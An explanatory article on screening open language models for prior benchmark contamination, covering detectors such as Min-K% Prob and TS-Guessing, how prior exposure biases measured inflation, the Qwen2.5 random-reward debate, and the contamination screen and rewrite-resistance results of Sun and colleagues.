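# Screening language models for prior benchmark contamination before controlled experiments

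## Why a controlled experiment needs a model that has not seen the benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with known answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects. A score is evidence of ability only if the model has not seen the questions before the test. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and the web contains copies of most popular benchmarks, often with worked solutions. A model that saw a question in training may answer it from memory.

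*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024) defines contamination broadly, as any leakage of evaluation data into training data. In the simplest case, the training text contains a question's exact wording and its answer. It may also contain the question alone, so that the model learns the wording but not the solution. Or it may contain a paraphrase or translation, which a developer who searches for matching strings of words will usually miss. A model can also be contaminated indirectly, if a developer trains it on the output of an older, contaminated model that reproduces a benchmark solution, even though nobody added the benchmark itself to the training data.

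### Measure, contaminate, measure again

A researcher can find out how many points contamination adds to a score by measuring a model's accuracy on a benchmark, training a copy of the model on the benchmark's items, and measuring the copy's accuracy. The two models differ only in that extra training, so the researcher attributes the difference in score to it. Comparing released models cannot isolate this effect, because they differ in size, data and training method all at once. Training on the items as an experimental treatment is deliberate contamination, while any exposure the model had to them before the experiment is prior contamination.

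Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, used this design with ten models and five benchmarks to test whether rewriting a benchmark's questions protects it. The mild treatment trained the models for one pass on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 general instruction-following examples. The intensive treatment trained them for three passes on the benchmark alone. They fault earlier studies of this kind for never checking that the starting model was clean, because if it had already seen the benchmark, its "before" score is not the uncontaminated baseline the researcher assumes.

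The surest remedy is to train the model from scratch and control all its training data. Ravaut and colleagues describe one such experiment that trained three versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019: one on its ordinary data, one with the input texts of four evaluation datasets added, and one with both the texts and their labels added. Contamination raised performance on all the tasks. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment that added the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, to a pretraining corpus. With just one copy added, the model's prediction error on the test set fell below the floor that the error should approach on unseen text.

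Training a model from scratch is expensive, though, and researchers who want results about the models people use have to start from released ones. Developers seldom publish the training data for these models, so researchers have to screen them for contamination. Sun and colleagues ran three contamination tests on fourteen candidate models and kept only those that passed every test on every benchmark.

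### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a procedure for inferring from a model's behaviour whether the model trained on a given text. Some detectors use the probability the model assigns to the text, and others check whether the model can finish a question from its opening words. Contamination is a property of a model-benchmark pair, because a model can be clean on one benchmark and contaminated on another.

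Suppose a detector scores each item from 0 to 100, with higher scores for text that looks more familiar to the model. Five items that the model saw in training score 35, 50, 70, 80 and 90. Five that it never saw score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60. There are 25 ways to pair a seen item with an unseen one, and the seen item scores higher in 22 of them. That proportion, 0.88, is the detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

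Screening must classify a whole pair of model and benchmark, so suppose the detector averages its scores for the individual items. Researchers test it on 100 pairs that they know to be clean and 40 that they know to be contaminated, and set a threshold of 55, above which it flags a pair as contaminated. It flags five of the clean pairs, a false alarm rate of 5%, and 24 of the contaminated pairs, a power of 60%. It misses the other 16 contaminated pairs.

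Suppose a new candidate scores 52 and passes. Eight of the 100 clean pairs scored 52 or more, so the candidate's p-value, the probability that a clean pair would score at least this high, is about 0.08. This does not mean the candidate has an 8% chance of being clean, because that chance also depends on how often contaminated pairs score about 52 and how common contamination is among candidates.

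A detector's power depends on the contamination there is to find, so the 60% figure holds only for contamination like that in the 40 test pairs. If the contaminated models in those pairs had read every item ten times, the detector might have almost no power against a model that had read a tenth of the items once. The share of items that a model saw in training is its exposed fraction. False reassurance is the mistake of treating a pass as proof of no contamination when the detector had little power to find any. A positive control, meaning a model known to be contaminated, guards against the crudest version of this mistake, because a detector that cannot flag the control should not be used to clear a candidate.

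### What prior contamination does to the measurement

Let *a* be the model's accuracy on items it has never met and *c* its accuracy on items after deliberate contamination. The true inflation is *c* − *a*. Suppose that the model has already memorised a share *s* of the items, that these are no harder or easier than the rest, and that prior exposure works exactly like the deliberate kind. The baseline then mixes two sorts of item:

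baseline = (1 − *s*)*a* + *sc*

Deliberate contamination brings every item to *c*, and so

measured inflation = *c* − (1 − *s*)*a* − *sc* = (1 − *s*)(*c* − *a*)

Prior contamination reduces the measured effect in proportion to the share of items it reached, *s*. Suppose a model scores 50% on unexposed items and 95% on contaminated ones, and *s* = 0.3. The baseline is then 63.5% instead of 50%, and the measured inflation is 31.5 points instead of 45. Researchers can't detect this from the scores, because the final accuracy is 95% in either case and a baseline of 63.5% looks like that of a somewhat better model. If a second model with the same true inflation is clean, the experiment will show a difference of 13.5 points between the two, which a researcher might well attribute to size or architecture.

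By the same arithmetic, prior contamination makes the remedies that Sun and colleagues test look more effective than they are. They score a rewriting strategy by its "resistance", the share of rewritten questions on which the model's result, right or wrong, stays the same after contamination with the original benchmark. Suppose contamination would change a clean model's result on 20% of questions, for a resistance of 0.80. If 30% of those changes happened before the experiment began, only 14% of results would change during it, and the strategy would score 0.86.

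Prior exposure is often weaker than deliberate contamination, because a model may have seen an item only once, early in training, or without its answer. Let *k* be the strength of prior exposure relative to deliberate contamination, where *k* = 1 means full memorisation and *k* = 0 means no effect on the baseline. The measured inflation becomes (1 − *ks*)(*c* − *a*). With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 1/3, the model scores 65% on the previously seen items, the baseline is 54.5%, and the measured inflation is 40.5 points. Only the product *ks* matters here, so fully memorising a tenth of the items reduces the measured inflation as much as memorising three tenths of them at *k* = 1/3. A detector may give very different results in these two cases.

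The formula also assumes that an item the model saw before ends up at the same accuracy *c* as any other. If that assumption fails, the bias can run in the opposite direction. Suppose a light treatment raises accuracy on unseen items from 50% to 60%, but 30% of the items left a trace in the model that adds nothing to baseline accuracy and lets the same treatment raise accuracy on those items to 90%. The measured gain is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 points, whereas a clean model would have gained 10. Prior contamination can therefore hide an effect or create a false one, depending on whether the stored answers affect accuracy before the treatment or only after it.

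Dilution probably affects ordinary research on methods as well as contamination experiments. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) introduces a method for making models reason in explicit steps, and its gains on MATH and GSM8K were modest. On a contamination test for MATH, the four models scored between 26.3% and 70.8%, compared with about 14.8% for an older model, Pythia-1.4B. One proposed explanation is that the models already solved many items from memory, so the new method had less room to improve their results. This is plausible, but a method with little effect would also produce modest gains.

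### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a standard way to improve a model's mathematical ability. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded responses more probable. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward for the responses to the same problem.

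The method ought to fail when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi (2026) state in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of research on faulty rewards, that random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the rate at which wrong answers earn a reward and the rate at which right answers miss one. If a coin toss decides each reward, both rates are one half, so the signal is zero and, in theory, the model should drift aimlessly.

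In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on a separate set of mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%. They changed only the reward rule.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
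| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than all the models, every reward except the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

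Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to the model's habit of writing Python code, not to contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses, though it could not run it, and 60.9% of those responses were correct, against 28.0% of the others. Training of almost any kind raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Shao and colleagues also got a good part of the gain without training by forcing each response to begin by announcing that it would use Python, which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. They proposed that coin-toss rewards worked because GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a word, and this "clipping" favours whatever the model was already likely to produce.

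In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 was already likely to produce the benchmark's answers because it had seen them. The alternative was that the model was so good at mathematics that even noisy training helped it. They reproduced the odd MATH-500 gains from noisy training, then gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems, many of which could not be solved from the text provided. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the model, its exact completions fell to 0% and its correct answers to 2%.

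For the second half of the test, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random integers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and held back 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. Because the answers run to many decimals, they gave partial credit for near misses. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, past the best of sixteen attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable, with slight gains at five steps that faded at ten. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues argue that if mathematical strength explained the MATH-500 result, random rewards should have helped here too.

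The completion result is hard to explain without contamination. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) found serious faults in looser versions of that test, but exact matching at a 60% prefix gave no false alarms and confirmed a signal specific to Qwen2.5. The inference from RandomCalculation is weaker, because its problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. They are long sums with no words to interpret, and they came with a different reward scale. A reasoning habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these.

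The "before" score had a further problem. Wu and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when they wrapped each question in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised scores for the same starting models, and found that most of the papers had reported baselines that were far too low. Any error in the baseline, whatever its cause, changes the measured effect by the same number of points.

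### The dispute over the explanation

The later exchange is about whether recall produced the gains. Nobody in it argues strongly that Qwen2.5 is free of MATH-500 contamination.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sides with Wu and colleagues and looks for evidence inside the model. As training with wrong rewards went on, the MATH-500 answers became increasingly predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the full text of the problems became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20. They could strengthen or suppress the gains by turning certain neurons in those layers up or down. This is good evidence of a mechanism, but they classed questions as "leaked" if the model got them wrong before training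 and right afterwards, so their choice of sample assumes part of the conclusion.

Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, and it and MATH-500 showed the largest shifts under spurious rewards. But in Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each, hardly more than Llama's 0%. Either the gains on MinervaMath came from something other than recall, or the completion test failed to detect the contamination.

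Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both the clipping account and the contamination account. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and switching it off often improved the results. They argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the task, because a model that is mostly right has fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training without clipping broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may well be contaminated, made no comparable gain. This suggests that contamination is not sufficient for such gains. The Llama result is weaker evidence against the contamination account, because Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in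 both the original Llama and the stronger model.

The strongest evidence that recall is not the whole explanation comes from problems that did not exist before the experiment. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. A version from the last stage of that training, when the developers had begun to add task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs on its own responses; the best run reached 57%. A version from just before that stage gained little. In another test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens (scraps of words) and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in the best run, but training barely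 changed accuracy when they removed the instruction as well. Those prompts contained no problem to remember, but the model could draw on a way of responding to mathematics problems, which it had presumably picked up from similar material.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy under one random seed and lowered it under another, while algorithms that follow the true gradient left it roughly unchanged. The effect also occurs outside Qwen and mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped Llama on two types of logic puzzle.

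Qwen2.5 had almost certainly seen MATH-500, and recall probably accounts for part of its gains there, but training that carries no information can also raise scores on questions a model has never seen. Training on benchmark items teaches a model the format and style of the answers as well as their content, and even a model that has not seen the benchmark will gain from both. In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend a spurious-reward run as a control for reinforcement learning. In a contamination experiment, the equivalent control would be a second copy of the model, trained on the same number of questions of the same form from outside the benchmark. The second copy's gain estimates how much of the first copy's gain does not come from memorizing the items, but only if the starting model has not seen the benchmark. If it has, the control training might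 itself help the model recall benchmark answers it had already memorized, and the researcher would then mistake that recall for an effect of format and style.

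## The screen step by step: fourteen candidates, three detectors, five benchmarks

Sun and colleagues wanted clean models so that they could judge whether rewriting benchmark questions remedies contamination. Rewriting a benchmark with a language model costs much less than creating a new one. GPQA has only 448 questions, and having experts write them cost more than $120,000. Sun and colleagues tested 20 rewriting strategies, including two new combinations of their own, and used GPT-4o to produce all the rewritten questions.

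Sixteen of the strategies are meant to preserve the meaning of a question. They replace words with synonyms, add typos, translate the text, shuffle the answer options, or combine several such changes. For example, "At which temperature does water freeze?" might become a question about when water turns into ice. The other four strategies write a new question on the same subject, such as how impurities and air pressure affect the freezing point.

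Sun and colleagues posted the preprint on 20 March 2025, and ICML, a machine learning conference, published the paper in July. Both versions have the same candidates, detector scores, thresholds and exclusions. For the conference version, Sun and colleagues reworded the main finding and added resistance scores for individual models.

### Fidelity and resistance

Earlier studies judged rewrites by average accuracy, and some looked for a drop. If a contaminated model scores 80% on the original questions and 30% on the rewritten ones, the rewrite has presumably removed some of its advantage, but nobody can tell whether 30% is the right score without knowing how the model did before contamination. Other studies compared the result with that earlier score and counted a rewrite as successful if the two matched. Sun and colleagues object that the averages can match even when the model gets entirely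 different questions right. On a five-question test, a model that gets questions 1 and 2 right scores 40%, and so does a model that gets questions 4 and 5 right.

They therefore record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one, and compare the resulting lists question by question. The normalised Hamming distance, H, is the share of questions on which two lists differ. Let *M* be the clean model and *M′* its contaminated copy, let *D* be the original benchmark and *D′* the rewritten one, and let *R*(*M*, *D*) be the list of results for *M* on *D*. Then

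fidelity = 1 − H(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D′*))

resistance = 1 − H(*R*(*M*, *D′*), *R*(*M′*, *D′*))

Fidelity is thus the share of questions on which the clean model's result survives the rewrite, and resistance the share on which it survives contamination. Here is an invented example with five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
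| Clean model, rewritten questions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contaminated model, rewritten questions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clean model's two lists agree only on question 5, so fidelity is 1/5, even though accuracy is 60% on both versions. Contamination changes the results on questions 1 and 2, so resistance is 3/5. A good rewrite has to score well on both measures. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives a fidelity of 1 but no protection. Replacing GSM8K's questions with history questions would probably give high resistance, but the benchmark would no longer test mathematics.

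A later experiment supports comparing results question by question. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied methods that leave the questions unchanged but alter how a contaminated model chooses its words, to stop it from reciting memorised answers. One such method, LNE-blocking, reduced the gap in average accuracy between a contaminated Llama-2 model and the clean model from 31.9 percentage points to 2.4. Hou and colleagues then estimated the chance of a correct answer to each question from 50 attempts, and averaged the gaps within groups of questions that were similarly hard for the clean model. On that measure, the gap was 0.293 with LNE-blocking and 0.326 without it. The method had suppressed too much on some questions and too little on others, and these errors had cancelled out in the average accuracy.

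The same study also points to a weakness in scoring each question as right or wrong. When Hou and colleagues twice sampled one answer per GSM8K question from the same clean model, the results differed on 19% of the questions. An unchanged model would therefore have a resistance of 0.81 under this scoring. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem on multiple-choice benchmarks by taking the option the model gives the highest probability. In the conference version, they list probabilistic scoring as future work.

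Resistance also counts every change in a result, whether or not memorisation caused it. After mild contamination with GSM8K, Falcon3-10B's accuracy on the original questions rose by only 0.8 points, but its resistance was 0.817, so 18.3% of its results had changed. These figures imply that nearly half of the changes were from right to wrong. If those changes come from fine-tuning in general, no rewrite can prevent them.

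### How prior contamination would distort the two scores

If prior exposure works like the deliberate kind and has reached a share *s* of the items, a true resistance *r* appears as

measured resistance = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

With *s* = 0.3, a true resistance of 0.70 is measured as 0.79 and, as in the earlier example, 0.80 is measured as 0.86. Sun and colleagues compare each rewrite with the unrewritten benchmark, so the difference between two resistance scores matters more to them than either score alone. If the true resistance is 0.70 without a rewrite and 0.80 with one, the rewrite's measured advantage is 7 points instead of 10.

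The effect of prior contamination on measured fidelity depends on the rewrite. Suppose two rewrites each have a true fidelity of 0.90, and a model could answer half the questions without memorisation. It has memorised 30% of the originals and gets all of those right. If a light rewrite lets the model recognise the memorised questions, it gets them right in both versions, and measured fidelity rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93. If a heavy rewrite prevents recognition, the model gets only half of their rewritten versions right, and measured fidelity falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Contamination could therefore make heavy rewrites look unfaithful to the original benchmark when they had only stopped the model from reciting memorised answers. Sun and colleagues report a conflict between fidelity and resistance as their main finding, so their conclusion depends on the screen more than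 it might seem.

### Eleven tests for each model

All fourteen candidates were chat or instruction-following versions, and anyone can download their weights. They came from nine developers and ranged in size from 1 billion to 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Sun and colleagues used one detector from each of three families:

- Min-K% Prob finds the words or word fragments in a question that the model considered least likely and averages their log-probabilities, on the theory that familiar text contains fewer surprises.
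- The Sharded Rank Comparison Test checks whether the model gives the benchmark's items a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders.
- TS-Guessing hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it.

They ran these on four benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (grade-school science), MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that test whether a model's answers are truthful) and GSM8K. They also used a fifth, RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places, but did not screen for it.

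| Benchmark | Items used | Min-K% Prob flags a score at or above | Sharded Rank Comparison Test flags | TS-Guessing flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | the model's WikiMIA score | *p* < 0.05 | overlap > 0.4 |
| MMLU | 1,000 | the model's WikiMIA score | *p* < 0.05 | overlap > 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | the model's WikiMIA score | *p* < 0.05 | overlap > 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | the model's LiveBench score | *p* < 0.05 | not run |
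| RepliQA | 1,000 | not run | not run | not run |

The MMLU items are 50 questions from each of 20 subjects. TS-Guessing works by hiding answer options, which GSM8K doesn't have, so there were eleven tests per model instead of twelve.

The Min-K% Prob threshold is the model's own score on another body of text, so it differs from model to model. For GSM8K that text is LiveBench, a benchmark designed to avoid contamination. For the other three benchmarks it is WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages for testing detectors, and the thresholds run from −5.65 for Llama-3.1-8B to −14.22 for gemma-7b. For the Sharded Rank Comparison Test, Sun and colleagues kept the original 5% significance level. TS-Guessing compares the model's guess with the hidden option by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues set its threshold at 0.4 without giving a reason.

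Sun and colleagues exempt RepliQA because its content is fictional and its release, on 9 December 2024, was recent. The release date is the stronger reason, because fictional content stops a model from learning the answers elsewhere but would not stop a developer from training on RepliQA itself. The candidate closest to that date was Falcon3-10B, which its developer announced the same month, though most of its training presumably came earlier. The fictional content does make exposure easier to notice, because a model that has not seen the documents has almost no way to know the answers. The published accuracy gains, retention rates and resistance scores imply that the ten models that passed the screen answered only about 1% to 5% of RepliQA questions correctly before contamination, which fits the assumption that they had not seen it.

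### Four models out, ten in

The 154 tests produced seven flags, which fell on four models.

| Excluded model | Detector | Benchmark | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Min-K% Prob | ARC-Challenge | −7.97 | −8.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | TS-Guessing | ARC-Challenge | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | TS-Guessing | MMLU | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| gemma-7b-it | Min-K% Prob | ARC-Challenge | −14.11 | −14.22 |
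| gemma-7b-it | TS-Guessing | TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-7B-0724-Instruct | Min-K% Prob | ARC-Challenge | −8.27 | −8.27 |
| OLMo-7B-0724-Instruct | Sharded Rank Comparison Test | TruthfulQA | *p* = 0.044 | 0.05 |

The treatment of ties affected the results. OLMo's Min-K% Prob score on ARC-Challenge equals the threshold to two decimals, which counts as a flag because the rule is "meets or exceeds". Phi-3-medium had a *p*-value of 0.050 on MMLU and passed, because the Sharded Rank Comparison Test flags only values below 0.05.

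The unanimity rule applies to whole models. Llama-3.2-1B got one flag, on ARC-Challenge, and Sun and colleagues dropped it from all five benchmarks. They kept these ten:

- Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta
- Yi-1.5-6B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI
- Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from Alibaba
- vicuna-7b-v1.5, from a group of universities
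- Falcon3-10B-Instruct, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates
- Phi-3-medium-128k-instruct, from Microsoft
- DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, from DeepSeek

### Contaminating the ten models

Sun and colleagues contaminated each of ten models with each of five benchmarks, making 50 pairs. They did this in two ways for each pair, adjusting all of the model's parameters each time. The intensive recipe, three passes over the benchmark alone, is meant to imitate a developer who cheats on purpose. The mild recipe, one pass over the benchmark mixed with general examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, is meant to imitate an accident during original training.

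The mild recipe is stronger than "one pass" suggests, because Sun and colleagues put three copies of the benchmark into the mixture. Both recipes train the model on every item three times and differ only in how much other material surrounds the items. The benchmark makes up between 11% and 17% of the examples in the mild recipe, but its share of a real pretraining corpus would be tiny. Neither recipe resembles training on a question once among trillions of words.

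Sun and colleagues then checked that the treatment had worked. Accuracy rose in every case, though the gains varied widely between models. In most cases, more than 90% of previously correct answers stayed correct. RepliQA was the main exception, with retention as low as 37.5%, but the models had initially answered so few of its questions correctly that a handful of changes could produce that figure.

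Sun and colleagues checked whether the models had kept their general abilities by measuring perplexity on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, another instruction dataset. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. They describe perplexity as largely unchanged. It usually fell, but for Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 9.23 to 15.06 after intensive contamination with RepliQA. At least in that case, the training had probably done more than add memorised answers.

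The contamination step also gave Sun and colleagues 100 models that had certainly been trained on a benchmark. These would have been natural positive controls for the screen, but they report detector scores only for the original candidates.

### No rewrite did well on both scores

For each strategy, Sun and colleagues tested whether resistance across the ten models was significantly higher than with no rewrite at all, at the 5% level. The results on MMLU are typical of the pattern they found:

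| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonym replacement | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question about relations between concepts | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

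ITD, from *Inference-Time Decontamination* (2024), adds context to the question and rewords both the question and the answer options. MPA does the same, but also adds more wrong options and shuffles all the options. These two combinations gave significant improvements on some benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and RepliQA. None of the sixteen meaning-preserving strategies gave significant improvements on every benchmark.

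The four strategies that involve writing new questions significantly improved resistance on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. In the preprint's abstract, they nevertheless state that no existing strategy significantly improves resistance on all benchmarks. In the conference version, they limit that claim to the meaning-preserving strategies and add that the others sacrifice fidelity for resistance. In both versions, they conclude that no strategy combines high fidelity with high resistance.

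The rewrites clearly caused some of the lost fidelity. TruthfulQA asks at what age people can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. MPA changed this to a question about the United States, which made that answer wrong. Examples like this are good evidence that the conflict between the two scores is at least partly real, regardless of what the models had seen before.

The results on two benchmarks are harder to interpret. On GSM8K, mild contamination gave a resistance of 0.748 with no rewrite and 0.768 with the best one. If much of the change there is the kind Falcon3-10B showed, even a perfect rewrite could improve the score only slightly. On RepliQA, every rewrite had a fidelity above 0.95, including translation into Chinese, whose fidelity was between 0.74 and 0.81 on the other benchmarks. The clean models got nearly every RepliQA question wrong in any form, so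 their results on the original and rewritten questions were bound to agree.

### How other studies chose their starting models

Sun and colleagues criticize three earlier studies for not checking their starting models, and say these studies also typically relied on a single recipe. One is *Inference-Time Decontamination*. Another is *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023), which translates questions into other languages and back and has GPT-3 paraphrase them. The third, *Automating Dataset Updates Towards Reliable and Timely Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), is the source of the four strategies for writing new questions.

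The omission could have misled these studies about which rewrites work. In the earlier example, the model's supposedly clean accuracy was 63.5% instead of 50%. A rewrite that removed all the benefit of memorisation would bring the contaminated model down to 50% and seem to have made the test 13.5 points too hard, while one that left 13.5 points of inflation would match the baseline exactly and seem to work.

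*Inference-Time Decontamination* trained a model on half of the test data, so the other half can serve as a control for format and style. This control does not correct for prior contamination. If the split is random, earlier exposure reached both halves equally, so the difference between them shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *s*, as the difference between before and after training.

No later study appears to have adopted the three-detector screen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses TS-Guessing to compare a newly generated benchmark with older ones rather than to choose models. The paper suggests that patterns in some of the new problems may have helped models guess the hidden option. If so, TS-Guessing can give a positive signal on questions that no model has seen.

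Hou and colleagues deliberately contaminated models without first running detectors on them. They included Pythia-12B because its training data are public, so anyone can check them for the benchmark. They also built a reference model for each comparison by training the base model on 1,840 OpenOrca examples and 660 questions from GSM8K's training set. They called this model clean, then trained it further on the same OpenOrca examples and 660 questions from the test set. Both models had been trained on GSM8K's format, so the difference between them is closer to the effect of memorising particular questions than a comparison with the untreated base model would be. But Hou and colleagues report no check of the original training data for the other two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-4-E2B. If either model's original data included GSM8K's test questions, further training on the training set would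 not have removed that exposure, and the "clean" reference would be contaminated too.

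## Scoring the least likely tokens

Min-K% Prob produced three of the screen's seven flags, all on ARC-Challenge. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, designed it to decide whether a model trained on a given passage when the model's training data are secret. Privacy researchers call this task membership inference, because the goal is to infer whether a record is a member of the training set, and they call a method for doing it an attack.

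### From token probabilities to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Min-K% Prob takes the natural logarithm of each probability, keeps the lowest *k*% of the results and averages them:

Min-K% Prob(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

The sum includes only the tokens kept, and *E* is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues tried values of *k* from 10 to 50 on a validation set, then used 20. Log-probabilities are negative, so a higher score is closer to zero and means the text was more predictable. A higher score therefore counts as a sign that the model was trained on the text.

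Here is an example with ten tokens and invented probabilities, before and after a model trains on the sentence:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| baker | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| sold | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| twelve | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| pies | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| and | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| gave | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| seven | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| to | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| neighbours | 0.004 | 0.10 |

With *k* = 20, only two of the ten tokens count, "baker" and "neighbours" in both columns. Before training, their log-probabilities are −6.91 and −5.52, so the score is −6.21. After training, they are −4.61 and −2.30, so the score is −3.45.

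Training on a passage tends to raise the probability of all its tokens, but names, numbers and odd word choices have much more room to rise than a word like "to", which was already easy to predict. An unseen passage will usually contain a few very unlikely tokens, while a memorised one should contain hardly any. In the example, the average over all ten tokens rises by 1.58 and Min-K% Prob rises by 2.76. The larger rise is useful only if the scores of unseen sentences do not also vary more, which they may well do when each score depends on so few tokens.

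A passage can also contain few surprising tokens because it is plainly written. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text as seen when it consists of common words. A later variant, Min-K%++, is meant to correct for this by standardising each token's log-probability. It subtracts the expected log-probability under the model's predictions for that position and divides by the standard deviation. This requires the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, which developers of closed models do not usually provide.

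### WikiMIA and the missing threshold

To test the method, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles about events. The seen half consists of 394 articles from before 2017, which were very probably in the tested models' training data because developers commonly train on Wikipedia. The unseen half consists of 394 articles created after 1 January 2023, too late to be in that data. Shi and colleagues cut the articles into excerpts of 32 to 256 tokens and used ChatGPT to make a paraphrased version of the dataset.

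Min-K% Prob had an average AUROC of 0.72 across five models (2.8 billion to 66 billion parameters) and both versions of the text, compared with 0.67 for perplexity, which uses all the tokens. Detection improved with longer excerpts and larger models.

An AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, and Shi and colleagues did not choose one for WikiMIA. They did choose one in a separate study of whether GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books. They took 100 excerpts from each of 100 books, 50 that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023, and picked the threshold that classified the most excerpts correctly. That threshold was set for GPT-3 and books, so a researcher who wants to decide whether a model has trained on a benchmark has to find another.

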